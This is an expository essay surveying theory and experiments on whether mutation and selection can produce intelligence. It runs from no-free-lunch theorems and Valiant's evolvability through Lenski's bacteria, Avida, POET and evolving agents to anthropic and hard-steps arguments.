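The theorems average over all possible scoring functions, and in nearly all of these, similar candidates have unrelated scores. They therefore do not show that all methods are equally good on the problems that people or organisms face. A method that tries small changes to its best candidate can beat random search whenever similar candidates tend to have similar scores. The theorems also ignore how much effort each trial takes, and the main advantage of learning in Hinton and Nowlan's model was that its trials took less effort. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005),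 Wolpert and Macready showed that the result does not carry over to self-play, where candidates compete with each other and some methods are better on average over all problems.

The American mathematician and philosopher William Dembski used the theorems to argue for intelligent design in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). He and the engineer Robert Marks quantified the argument in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). If a blind search succeeds with probability p and a better one succeeds with probability q, they call log₂(q ÷ p) the active information of the better search. For example, a hint that raises the chance of finding the useful network in one attempt from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1 in 2 adds 19 bits of active information. They then argue that finding a good search method by blind search would take at least as much searching as the method saves. On this view, evolution succeeds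 only because its search already contains information about the answer, as the weasel program does, and Dembski attributes that information to a designer.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007) that the argument depends on treating all fitness functions as equally likely. If they were, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, yet most children are healthy, so real fitness functions are very different from a typical function among all the possible ones. Physics gives reasons for this. A slightly longer wing produces slightly more lift, and similar molecules tend to react in similar ways. Selection can use such regularities even if nobody has built a description of wings or eyes into the search.

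Dembski and Marks are right that a successful search needs some match between the method and the problem. Their conclusion about a designer doesn't follow, because regular physical laws can supply the match. A defender can still ask why the laws are regular, but that question is about physics as a whole, and selection can use the regularities whatever the answer. The theorems imply that iteration and feedback alone can produce intelligence only if the environment has structure, but they don't establish how much structure is enough.

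### Valiant's theory of evolvability

The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of which kinds selection can solve. He required more than eventual success, because a blind search can find anything given unlimited time.

In Valiant's model, an organism responds to conditions in its environment, such as the presence or absence of n chemicals. The ideal response is a function f that gives +1 (act) or −1 (don't act) for every combination of conditions. The organism's genes encode its actual response, a function r. Its performance is the average of f × r over the conditions it meets, which is 1 if it always responds correctly, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong.

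Each generation, mutation produces a limited set of variants of r. Selection estimates their performance from a limited number of experiences and keeps a variant that is noticeably better than r or, if there is none, one that is about as good. A class of functions is evolvable if some method of mutation can bring performance as close to 1 as desired, whichever function in the class is ideal. The number of variants, experiences and generations may grow only as a polynomial, such as n² or n³, which rules out exponential growth such as 2ⁿ. When n is 1,000, n² is a million and 2ⁿ has more than 300 digits.

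Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. A monotone conjunction is a rule such as "act if chemicals 1 and 2 are both present", with no conditions about absence. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) gives a proof in which mutation may add a chemical to the rule, remove one, or exchange one for another. Suppose the ideal rule is "1 and 2" and the organism starts with "3":

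| Organism's rule | Correct responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | all | 1 |

Every step here is a single mutation with a measurable benefit. Long rules apply too rarely for their effects to be measured. For example, a rule that requires 20 chemicals applies to only about one combination in a million. The proof therefore limits the organism's rule to a length that grows with the logarithm of n, which is enough because a shorter rule that almost never applies is nearly as accurate as a longer one.

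Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity rule acts if an odd number of the chemicals in a chosen set are present. If the ideal rule uses chemicals 1, 2 and 3, a parity rule that uses only 1 and 2 agrees with it exactly half the time, because chemical 3 reverses the answer in half of all cases. Its performance is therefore 0. Every parity rule except the ideal one scores 0, however many of the right chemicals it uses, so selection cannot favor rules that are closer to the ideal one.

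Using some other kind of rule as a stepping stone does not help. The squares of a function's correlations with all the parity rules add up to at most 1, so no function can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with more than 100 of them. If the smallest difference selection can detect is 0.1, a test can single out at most 100 parity rules, out of about a million (2²⁰) with 20 chemicals and about 10³⁰ with 100.

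A learner that sees individual cases can find a parity rule easily. Each case gives an equation about which chemicals count, and with n chemicals, slightly more than n cases are usually enough to identify all the ones that do. Selection has difficulty finding the rule because it reduces all of an organism's experiences to a single score before using them.

Computer scientists had already studied learners with a similar limitation. A statistical-query learner can ask only for averages over many cases, not for single cases, and the answers contain a small error. Selection is such a learner, because a variant's performance is such an average. If evolution takes T generations with M variants in each, a learner can imitate it with at most T × (M + 1) queries, one for each variant and one for the current organism in every generation. Anything evolvable is therefore also learnable from statistical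 queries.

Vitaly Feldman, another computer scientist, proved that the reverse also holds if the learner may ask only how well some function correlates with the ideal one. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains the method, which is to design mutations so that the survival of particular variants reveals the answers to the learner's questions. The proof shows what some process of mutation and selection could do, but the mutations it uses may look nothing like those of real organisms.

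What can evolve depends on the environment and on how performance is scored. In *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), Feldman recalls his proof that linear threshold functions are not evolvable if the method has to work however common or rare each combination of conditions is. Such a function acts when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cutoff, as a simple artificial neuron does. If organisms can respond in degrees and large mistakes are penalized more than small ones, any class that is learnable from general statistical queries in a known environment can evolve there without performance falling along the way.

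Valiant left open whether selection can learn rules that join monotone conjunctions with "or", such as "act if 1 and 2 are present, or if 3 and 4 are". In 2026, *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution*, by Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla, proved that this larger class is not evolvable, even when all combinations are equally common and 1% of responses may be wrong. The researchers built a family of rules that split the chemicals into groups and apply the same rarely satisfied condition to each group. The rules differ only in which chemicals belong to which group. Almost any test gives nearly the same score for every rule in the family, so the scores give almost no information about which rule is right, and even unlimited computation can't make up for that. The proof doesn't cover learning from individual cases, which may still be fast.

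These results rule out the idea that selection can find every useful function in a reasonable time, but they don't show that selection can't produce intelligence. A class counts as not evolvable if selection fails on some of its members, and an intelligent organism may never need those. Nobody has shown whether the functions that make up general intelligence belong to an evolvable class.

Valiant's original model does not include sexual reproduction. Varun Kanade added it in *Evolution with Recombination* (2011) and showed that it can greatly reduce the number of generations needed for some classes of functions, including conjunctions, though it requires a larger population. A larger population can therefore replace some of the generations, provided that organisms can combine their improvements.

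### Recombination as a learning algorithm

Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani connected sex to learning more directly in *Algorithms, Games, and Evolution* (2014). They showed that, under certain conditions, selection in a sexual population follows a learning algorithm called multiplicative weights.

*A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* introduces the algorithm with an investor who takes daily advice from n experts without knowing which are reliable. The investor gives every expert a weight. Each evening, the investor multiplies the weight of each expert who was right by 1 + ε and the weight of each expert who was wrong by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The investor then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Over time, the investor does nearly as well as the best single expert.

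In the population, the experts are alleles (alternative versions of a gene) and the weights are their frequencies. Suppose two alleles are equally common and their carriers have fitnesses of 1.01 and 0.99. After one generation their shares are 50.5% and 49.5%, exactly as with ε = 0.01. After 100 generations, the better allele's share is about 88%. *Making the most of potential* shows that in one form of the algorithm, the match is exact for any strength of selection. An allele's new frequency is its old frequency times its fitness, divided by the average fitness.

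An allele's fitness depends on the other genes it occurs with, so Chastain and his co-authors described the process as a game. Each gene is a player, its alleles are the available moves, and all players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the resulting organism. An allele does well if it works with many different alleles of the other genes. The algorithm is also equivalent to choosing allele frequencies that balance accumulated fitness against diversity, which may help explain why sexual populations remain so varied.

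Their proof assumed that selection is weak and that an organism's alleles of different genes are statistically independent. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, removed both assumptions and found that allele frequencies still follow the algorithm. But they concluded that the equivalence implies nothing about the population beyond what already follows from its settling into a stable state.

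A good learning rule for each gene also does not guarantee the best organism. Suppose one gene has alleles A and a, and another has B and b. Fitness is 1.10 for AB, 1.20 for ab and 1.00 for the two mixed combinations. If A and B each have a frequency of 80%, A's average fitness is 0.8 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 1.08, while a's is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1.04. B and b have the same averages as A and a. Selection therefore removes a and b, although ab is the fittest combination.

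In *Game changing mutation* (2025), Edhan and Hellman proved that in a similar model with no new mutations, average fitness keeps rising until the whole population has a single genotype, which may be only a local best, like AB. They point out that Chastain and his co-authors had not proved that the population settles. In Edhan and Hellman's account, a new mutation adds a move to the game. Most new mutations change nothing in the long run, but some make the old resting point unstable, and the population then moves to a fitter one.

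The feedback in this process comes from differences between organisms. Baez (2017) proves in *Information Geometry (Part 16)* that, under a precise definition of learning, the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. As the better allele approaches 100%, the variance approaches zero and learning stops until mutation or a change in the environment creates new differences. Multiplicative weights describes how selection changes the frequencies of existing alleles, but does not explain where useful new ones come from.

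### Evolution of the ability to vary

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that selection also improves the variation it acts on. Genes influence how a mutation affects the body, and those genes evolve too, so selection can shape the effects of mutation, which the standard picture treats as blind.

*Intelligent design without a creator?* (Watson, 2017) uses an animal's limbs as an example. If the front and hind legs vary independently, a taller animal requires several changes, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off than before. If the legs vary together, one mutation can lengthen them all. Suppose both pairs of legs are 10 units long and the ideal length is 12. The animal's loss is the squared distance of each pair from the ideal, plus ten times the squared difference between the pairs. It starts with a loss of 4 + 4 = 8. Lengthening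 only the front legs by one unit raises the loss to 1 + 4 + 10 = 15, so selection acts against the change. Lengthening both pairs by one unit reduces the loss to 1 + 1 = 2.

The connections between genes determine whether the legs vary together. Watson compares these connections to those in a neural network. Selection changes the connections between genes in the direction that increases fitness, as training adjusts a network's connections in the direction that increases reward. In computer models, Watson and his colleagues found that gene networks could store patterns that past selection had favoured, much as neural networks store patterns from their training. A population that has repeatedly needed taller or shorter bodies can therefore come to produce well-proportioned bodies of new sizes. Selection can't anticipate new problems, and the stored patterns help only if those problems resemble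 old ones.

Kostas Kouvaris, Watson and others took the comparison further in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2017). A neural network can overfit, meaning it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The simulated gene networks had the same problem. Two standard remedies from machine learning each helped them produce useful forms that selection had never favoured before: noise in the environment and a penalty for each connection.

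Watson's claim that evolution can improve "in exactly the same way" as a neural network is too strong. The two can change in the same direction at very different speeds, because a population has to wait for mutations instead of calculating a gradient. Valiant's definition already allows any method of mutation that a computer could carry out efficiently, so learning to vary better does not remove his limits, and a population still cannot learn parity.

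The theory weakens the contrast between blind variation and informed design. Mutations can be random in the DNA and still have effects on the body that reflect a long history of selection, which fits Campbell's view that shortcuts come from earlier searches. Computer models show that this can happen, but biologists still have to measure how much of the variation in living species has such a history.

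## Experiments with evolving programs and bacteria since 1988

Proofs about selection depend on assumptions about mutations and environments. Biologists and computer scientists have also observed what selection produces over thousands of generations, in flasks of bacteria and in computer simulations.

### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical cells. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) describes the routine. Each day, a researcher moves 1% of every population, about 3 million cells, to a flask of fresh broth. The cells multiply a hundredfold by the next day, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that researchers can revive later. Mutation is the only source of new variation, and nobody scores the bacteria. Cells that multiply faster make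 up a larger share of the next 1%.

All 12 populations adapted quickly at first, then more slowly but without stopping, and had similar fitness after 60,000 generations. Their useful mutations often occurred in the same genes. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that Lenski's group had assumed each beneficial mutation would drive its competitors extinct, but several branches often coexisted within a flask for long periods. Barrick's *Return of the coli* (2025) reports that the experiment resumed in Michigan at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, after a few years in Texas, and had passed 82,500 by late November. At 20 years per generation, humans would need about 1.65 million years to go through that many generations.

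The broth contains glucose as food and citrate to help the cells take up iron. *E. coli* can normally eat citrate only without oxygen, so for some 15 years the cells in the flasks couldn't use it as food. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that cells able to use a little citrate despite the oxygen appeared in one population just before generation 31,500. Shortly after generation 33,000, their descendants were using it well, and the population grew several-fold. In January 2003, a researcher noticed that the flask was unusually cloudy. No other population has evolved the ability since.

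The long delay could mean either that citrate use needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or that earlier mutations had first made it more likely. To test this, Blount revived frozen cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, about as many as one flask would grow in 77 years, or among another 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that all three of Blount's replays had this result, which favours the second explanation.

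The mutation that started citrate use duplicated a piece of DNA. This put a silent gene, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, under the control of a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Further copies then strengthened the weak new ability. The preparatory mutations spread before any cell could use citrate, so they must have spread by luck or for reasons other than their help with citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) add in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the population also had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition over other improvements subsided.

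In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that the result shows a strong dependence on history. Their group had earlier selected *E. coli* directly for citrate use and obtained citrate-using cells within about 100 generations. Both findings can be correct, because a cell that can use even a little citrate has a large advantage where citrate is the only food left, while in Lenski's flasks it still has to compete with cells that are good at using glucose. The delay therefore depended on how much advantage the first, weak version of the ability gave in that environment, as well as on earlier mutations.

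Lenski's flasks also limit what can evolve. Selection in an unchanging broth favors faster growth, but complex senses and memory are of little use there, so a million more generations might never produce anything like a nervous system.

### Tierra and Avida

Around 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program that could copy itself and put it into a simulated computer called Tierra. Copying was imperfect, and the programs competed for processor time and memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs diversified, and that some became parasites or formed symbioses. The parasites were too short to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray had not given the programs any task, so the parasitism and symbiosis came from the competition itself.

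Avida, a later system of the same kind, adds tasks for the programs to perform. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to test whether selection can build a function that needs many parts to work together. Each population had 3,600 programs, written with 26 possible instructions. The ancestor was 50 instructions long, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Each copy of the ancestor contained 0.225 mutations on average. Whenever a program copied itself, the copy replaced a neighbour or the parent.

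Programs needed energy to run. They could earn more of it by reading two strings of 32 bits and returning the correct result of a logic function. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, NAND gives 0111. The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 wherever the inputs agree, so its result here is 1001. A program has to combine at least five NAND operations to compute it, along with instructions that move the data around. The rewards rose with difficulty:

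| Function | NAND operations needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards for different functions were multiplied together. The eight simpler functions together gave a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and EQU multiplied that by another 32. A program could be rewarded for each function only once in its lifetime, and it got no reward for a function if even one bit of the output was wrong.

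The researchers ran each population for about 16,000 ancestral generations, with different sets of rewards:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, and EQU evolved at least once in each. Therefore, no particular simpler function was necessary, but some had to be rewarded. Without those rewards, EQU could not evolve, because no single mutation could enable the ancestor to perform even the simplest function. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, far too many to search without guidance.

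Lenski and colleagues followed one successful population step by step. Its final program descended from the ancestor in 344 steps, most of them single mutations, and EQU first appeared at step 111. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them would have destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so EQU had evolved largely from parts that were already useful.

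The route also included a harmful mutation, at step 110, which destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. The very next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so this version of the function depended on it. A loop that accepts only immediate improvements would have missed this route. Avida's populations could take it because a less fit program can survive briefly and leave offspring.

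One objection is that the researchers rigged the experiment by rewarding useful steps. They reply that evolutionary theory predicts complex features will evolve where simpler ones are also useful. That is a good answer for biology, but anyone who wants to evolve intelligence still needs an environment in which the steps towards it are rewarded. In Avida, people created one by choosing nine related functions and a reward for each.

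The failed populations also offer some evidence on speed. Their programs were shorter and reproduced faster, so these populations tested 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million where all functions earned rewards. They made 76% more trials but still failed, because almost every trial had the same result. Selection fails on Valiant's parity rules for a similar reason.

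### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a handwritten program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (2024), by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, tested whether such programs can arise from random code. The main experiments used a version of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions, and worked as follows:

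1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. A few byte values are instructions, and the others do nothing.
2. Pick two strings at random, join them and run the result as one program. The program can overwrite any part of itself, including its own instructions.
3. Cut the result in half and return both halves to the soup.
4. Repeat, with an occasional random change to a byte.

In 40% of runs, a self-copying program took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction, even though nothing in this procedure scores the strings. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes.

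Self-copiers present by luck in the starting code explain only a small part of the 40%. In a control that tested this, 3 in 1,000 random soups were soon full of copies, while a handwritten self-copier placed in the soup took over in 22% of cases. Random mutation wasn't necessary either, since about half the runs still had a takeover without it. New programs came mainly from strings rewriting themselves and each other.

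The choice of language mattered. No self-copying programs arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, although people can write them in it. An experimenter who picks a language in which short self-copying programs exist makes the search much easier before it begins.

At first, interaction between the programs seemed to be an especially good way to discover self-copiers. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested this with a detector that recognises a single self-copier before it spreads. They compared the interacting programs with strings drawn at random:

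| Where the strings came from | Strings tested before the first self-copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random, with instructions making up half the bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

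The last two rows involve some human knowledge. More instructions make a string more likely to do anything at all, and the value 64 helps place the program's reading and writing positions exactly one string apart, so that a copy lands in the right place. When Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only 1% of the bytes in each round, the search took 440 million tests with all byte values equally likely and 990,000 with the best choice of frequencies. The better source of variations cut the search by a factor of more than 400 without any change to the test.

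However, random mutation changes each string separately, so a self-copier that arises this way can spread only if the strings also interact. When Knierim and colleagues stopped the programs from combining pieces of code built up by earlier copying, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The group concluded that these interactions are not an unusually powerful search method and are a poor model of how organisms exchange genes.

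These experiments show that, in a suitable programming language, a program that copies itself can arise from random code in a few million trials. This weakens one reservation about what a blind loop can do, that selection needs something that already copies. But selection in the soup favors only persisting and copying, so once a fast copier fills it, a program that also solves problems has no advantage.

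### Wolfram's minimal models

In Avida, rewards rose in steps of known difficulty. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software company founder, studied how little structure adaptive evolution needs. Wolfram's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* uses cellular automata as its organisms. Each is a row of coloured cells that repeatedly produces a new row by a fixed rule. With three colours, and each new cell depending on three cells in the row above, a rule must cover 3³ = 27 cases, so there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, possible rules.

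Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* describes a search for a rule whose pattern grows from one coloured cell, lasts exactly 40 steps and then dies out. The search starts with a rule that produces nothing. It repeatedly changes one of the rule's 27 outcomes at random and keeps the change unless it moves the pattern's lifetime further from 40. Only 54 rules differ from any given rule in a single outcome, yet the search reaches the goal. Different runs find very different patterns, and most look nothing like a mechanism that an engineer would design.

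Wolfram attributes this success to computational irreducibility, his term for behaviour that nobody can predict without running the system step by step. He thinks simple rules produce so many kinds of complicated behaviour that a search usually finds a way forward. He then used the same method on a grid of simple rules, which learned to approximate a mathematical function after 50,000 random mutations, without gradients.

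Wolfram's models make Minsky's mesa problem look less general, because the search can progress even when a small change to a rule has large and unpredictable effects. But Wolfram chose problems with a graded score, where a pattern that lasts 20 steps is closer to the goal than one that lasts 10. His examples do not show that irreducibility would help if only the final answer counted, or that the method would work at the scale of a brain. Searching adaptively through trillions of rules for one whose pattern lasts 40 steps is also a far smaller problem than finding an agent that can cope with many different environments.

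### Why artificial worlds run out of novelty

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years, while artificial worlds tend to stop producing them. The main reason is that a fixed world has only a limited number of ways to succeed. Once a program in Avida performs all nine functions, it can still become more efficient, but it has no more functions to learn. In nature, organisms create new problems for each other. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* gives the example of the giraffe, which evolved in response to tall trees.

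A search can also stall long before it has exhausted the possibilities in its environment, because the best solution so far may be a dead end. The American computer scientist Kenneth Stanley noticed this in 2007 on Picbreeder, a website where people chose interesting pictures and a program generated variations of them. He started with an alien face and, by choosing variations, ended up with a sports car whose wheels had been the alien's eyes. Someone looking for a car from the start would probably have rejected the face.

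Stanley and Joel Lehman, then his student, turned this observation into novelty search. The method ignores the goal and scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from the behaviours most similar to it:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest behaviours.

In a maze, a robot's behaviour can be defined as the place where it ends up. If k is 3, a robot that ends in a crowded dead end, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 0.2. Another that ends in an unexplored corridor, at distances of 4, 5 and 6, has a novelty of 5, even if it is further from the exit. In one test, Lehman and Stanley evolved robots from scratch 40 times with each method. Selection for closeness to the exit produced a successful robot in 3 runs, and selection for novelty did so in 39.

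The maze suited novelty search because its walls made closeness to the exit a misleading measure of progress, and it was small enough that robots that kept going to new places would eventually reach the exit. Where there are vastly more possible behaviours, nearly all the new ones may be useless. People still have to decide which differences count as novel. If robots are scored on the novelty of their positions, a new way of moving their wheels isn't rewarded in itself.

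MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, searches for solutions that are both varied and good. Its users choose a few features of behaviour and divide their possible values into a grid. The program repeatedly picks a solution from the grid, mutates it and tests the result. The new solution takes the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. A slow walker with an unusual gait therefore competes only with others that walk in a similar way, and it may later have descendants that do well in another cell.

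Researchers used this method to give a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits, sorted by how much each leg touched the ground. After losing the use of a leg, the robot could quickly find another gait that worked. The collection only helped the robot adapt how it walked, and the grid only covered the kinds of variety its designers had listed.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Stanley, Lehman, Clune and Rui Wang released in 2019, evolves the tasks as well. It works with pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a two-legged walker that tries to cross it:

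1. Mutate existing courses to make new ones with different hills, trenches and stumps.
2. Keep new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
3. Improve each walker on its own course.
4. From time to time, try walkers on each other's courses, and let a better newcomer replace the resident.

The last step lets walkers reach good solutions indirectly. One walker had learned to cross flat ground while dragging its knee. POET moved it to a course with short stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright. When it returned to flat ground, it crossed much faster than before.

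Avida's designers had to create by hand a series of tasks that each build on earlier ones. POET partly automates this, but only within a narrow range, because every course is made of the same few kinds of obstacles and the only task is to cross it. Stanley hoped for an algorithm that would still do something interesting after a billion years. Such an algorithm would have to keep inventing new kinds of tasks, and its solvers would have to be able to become more complex to match.

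### Evolving agents at the Kempner Institute

A project at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the task and made the world much larger. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid of about a million squares. Each agent has its own small neural network, which chooses whether to move, eat, attack, rest or reproduce. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up their bodies. An agent that has collected enough can produce a child with a slightly mutated copy of its network. No agent learns during its lifetime, so behaviour changes only through mutation and selection.

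One world is a beach, with water on one side, land on the other, and food on both. In a typical run with agents that could sense only their own square and internal state, those in the water multiplied at first. Some then wandered onto land, could not find their way back and died, leaving their biomass there. By step 125,000, almost all the biomass was on land, and the population was nearly extinct. The last agent died around step 185,000.

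In a similar run, the agents also had a compass. The population again shrank as biomass piled up on the beach, but around step 150,000 some agents began to travel inland, eat and return to the water. Within 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population stayed largely stable until the run ended at step 2 million. The failures of earlier agents had created the rich food supply that made travelling inland advantageous, so part of the evaluator had changed without the programmers' intervention.

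On the largest beaches, such trips evolved in all four runs with a compass and in one of the four without. With a compass, they evolved in every run on grids of at least 256 × 256 squares, but less reliably on smaller grids, where populations were also more likely to die out. In a separate ocean world, agents that could see nearby squares spent less time moving and more time eating than blind agents. The sighted agents attacked less often, but about 75% of their attacks killed another agent.

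The project had no stated objective, but its designers still chose the sensors, the available actions and the rules for resources, and they put the food and water in places that made a compass useful. In John's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (2026), Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, says the aim is to find out which conditions lead to which behaviours, not to engineer better AI systems in the near term.

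None of these experiments has come close to general intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, which requires success in a wide range of environments. Avida's programs compute a few logic functions, and POET's walkers only walk. The Kempner agents have networks of only 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory, so they cannot recall where they last found water or learn from a mistake. Their most impressive achievement is moving back and forth between food and water.

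That is weak evidence against blind selection, because the trials were tiny compared with natural evolution. The largest Kempner world took only about 10 hours on a single high-end chip. The successes are also weak evidence that scaling up such trials would be enough, since each depended on an environment where a simple first version of the behaviour was already useful. The team is now spreading its simulations over several chips to make the worlds bigger. Walsman would like to see agents as capable as an octopus or a bird, but he does not know whether that will take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one.

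## What the evolution of human intelligence implies for machines, argued since 1976

No artificial world has evolved anything close to human intelligence, but natural selection produced it once. Some philosophers and engineers take that as evidence that people can build intelligent machines. The strength of this evidence depends on how much luck and searching evolution required.

### The evolutionary argument

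The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that the existence of intelligent animals should make engineers confident of matching them soon. He compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered long before people did. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument numbered premises, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, present roughly as follows:

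1. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Engineers could act on this argument in two ways. They could use their own methods, which requires the further premise that whatever was not hard for blind evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Evidence for that premise has to come from engineering. Or they could run an evolutionary search on a computer, which requires enough compute to repeat the relevant part of natural history.

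Both approaches also assume that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Moravec's comparison with flight is weak on this point. Flight cannot be very hard to evolve, because it evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, but human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows.

### What our own existence can tell us

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possible worlds. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In both worlds, anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, they can't work out the odds from their own evolution alone, just as someone who interviews only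 lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from the fact that they all won.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours theories on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You are one of these people:

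| Rule | Chance of heads before you know your room | Chance of heads once you know it is one of rooms 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the fact that humans evolved cannot distinguish the two worlds, because every member of the group would observe the same thing in both. Under SIA, the world where intelligence evolves easily becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable, because it contains that many more observers like us. That would save the evolutionary argument, but SIA also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to an infinite number of observers like us must be certain that they exist. Because SIA can outweigh almost any biological evidence, it is a poor basis for a conclusion about biology, and the details of Earth's history matter more.

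### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from the timing of human evolution. Human beings appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to how long a star burns, so it seemed odd that the two times were so close. He considered three possibilities for the average time that evolution needs to produce intelligent observers:

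- If it is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- If it is about the same, the match is a coincidence.
- If it is much longer, most planets run out of time, and the few that succeed usually do so late.

Carter chose the last possibility. He attributed the long average to a few "hard steps", each essential but unlikely to happen in the time available (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*).

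Suppose one such step takes 100 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion. The chance that the step happens in time is about 5%, and the chance that it happens in the first half of that time is about half as large. If two such steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing both is about 0.15%, and the chance of completing them in the first half is only a quarter of that. In general, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If T is the whole habitable period, then among the planets that succeed,

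share that have succeeded by time t = (t ÷ T)ⁿ.

With 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, human beings arrived after 80% of the available time:

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish this early or earlier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

This makes a very long series of hard steps implausible. But the formula doesn't contain the average wait for a step, so we can learn almost nothing from the timing about how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson explained this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, they took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The three hardest locks took similar times because anyone who took a typical time on them would have failed.

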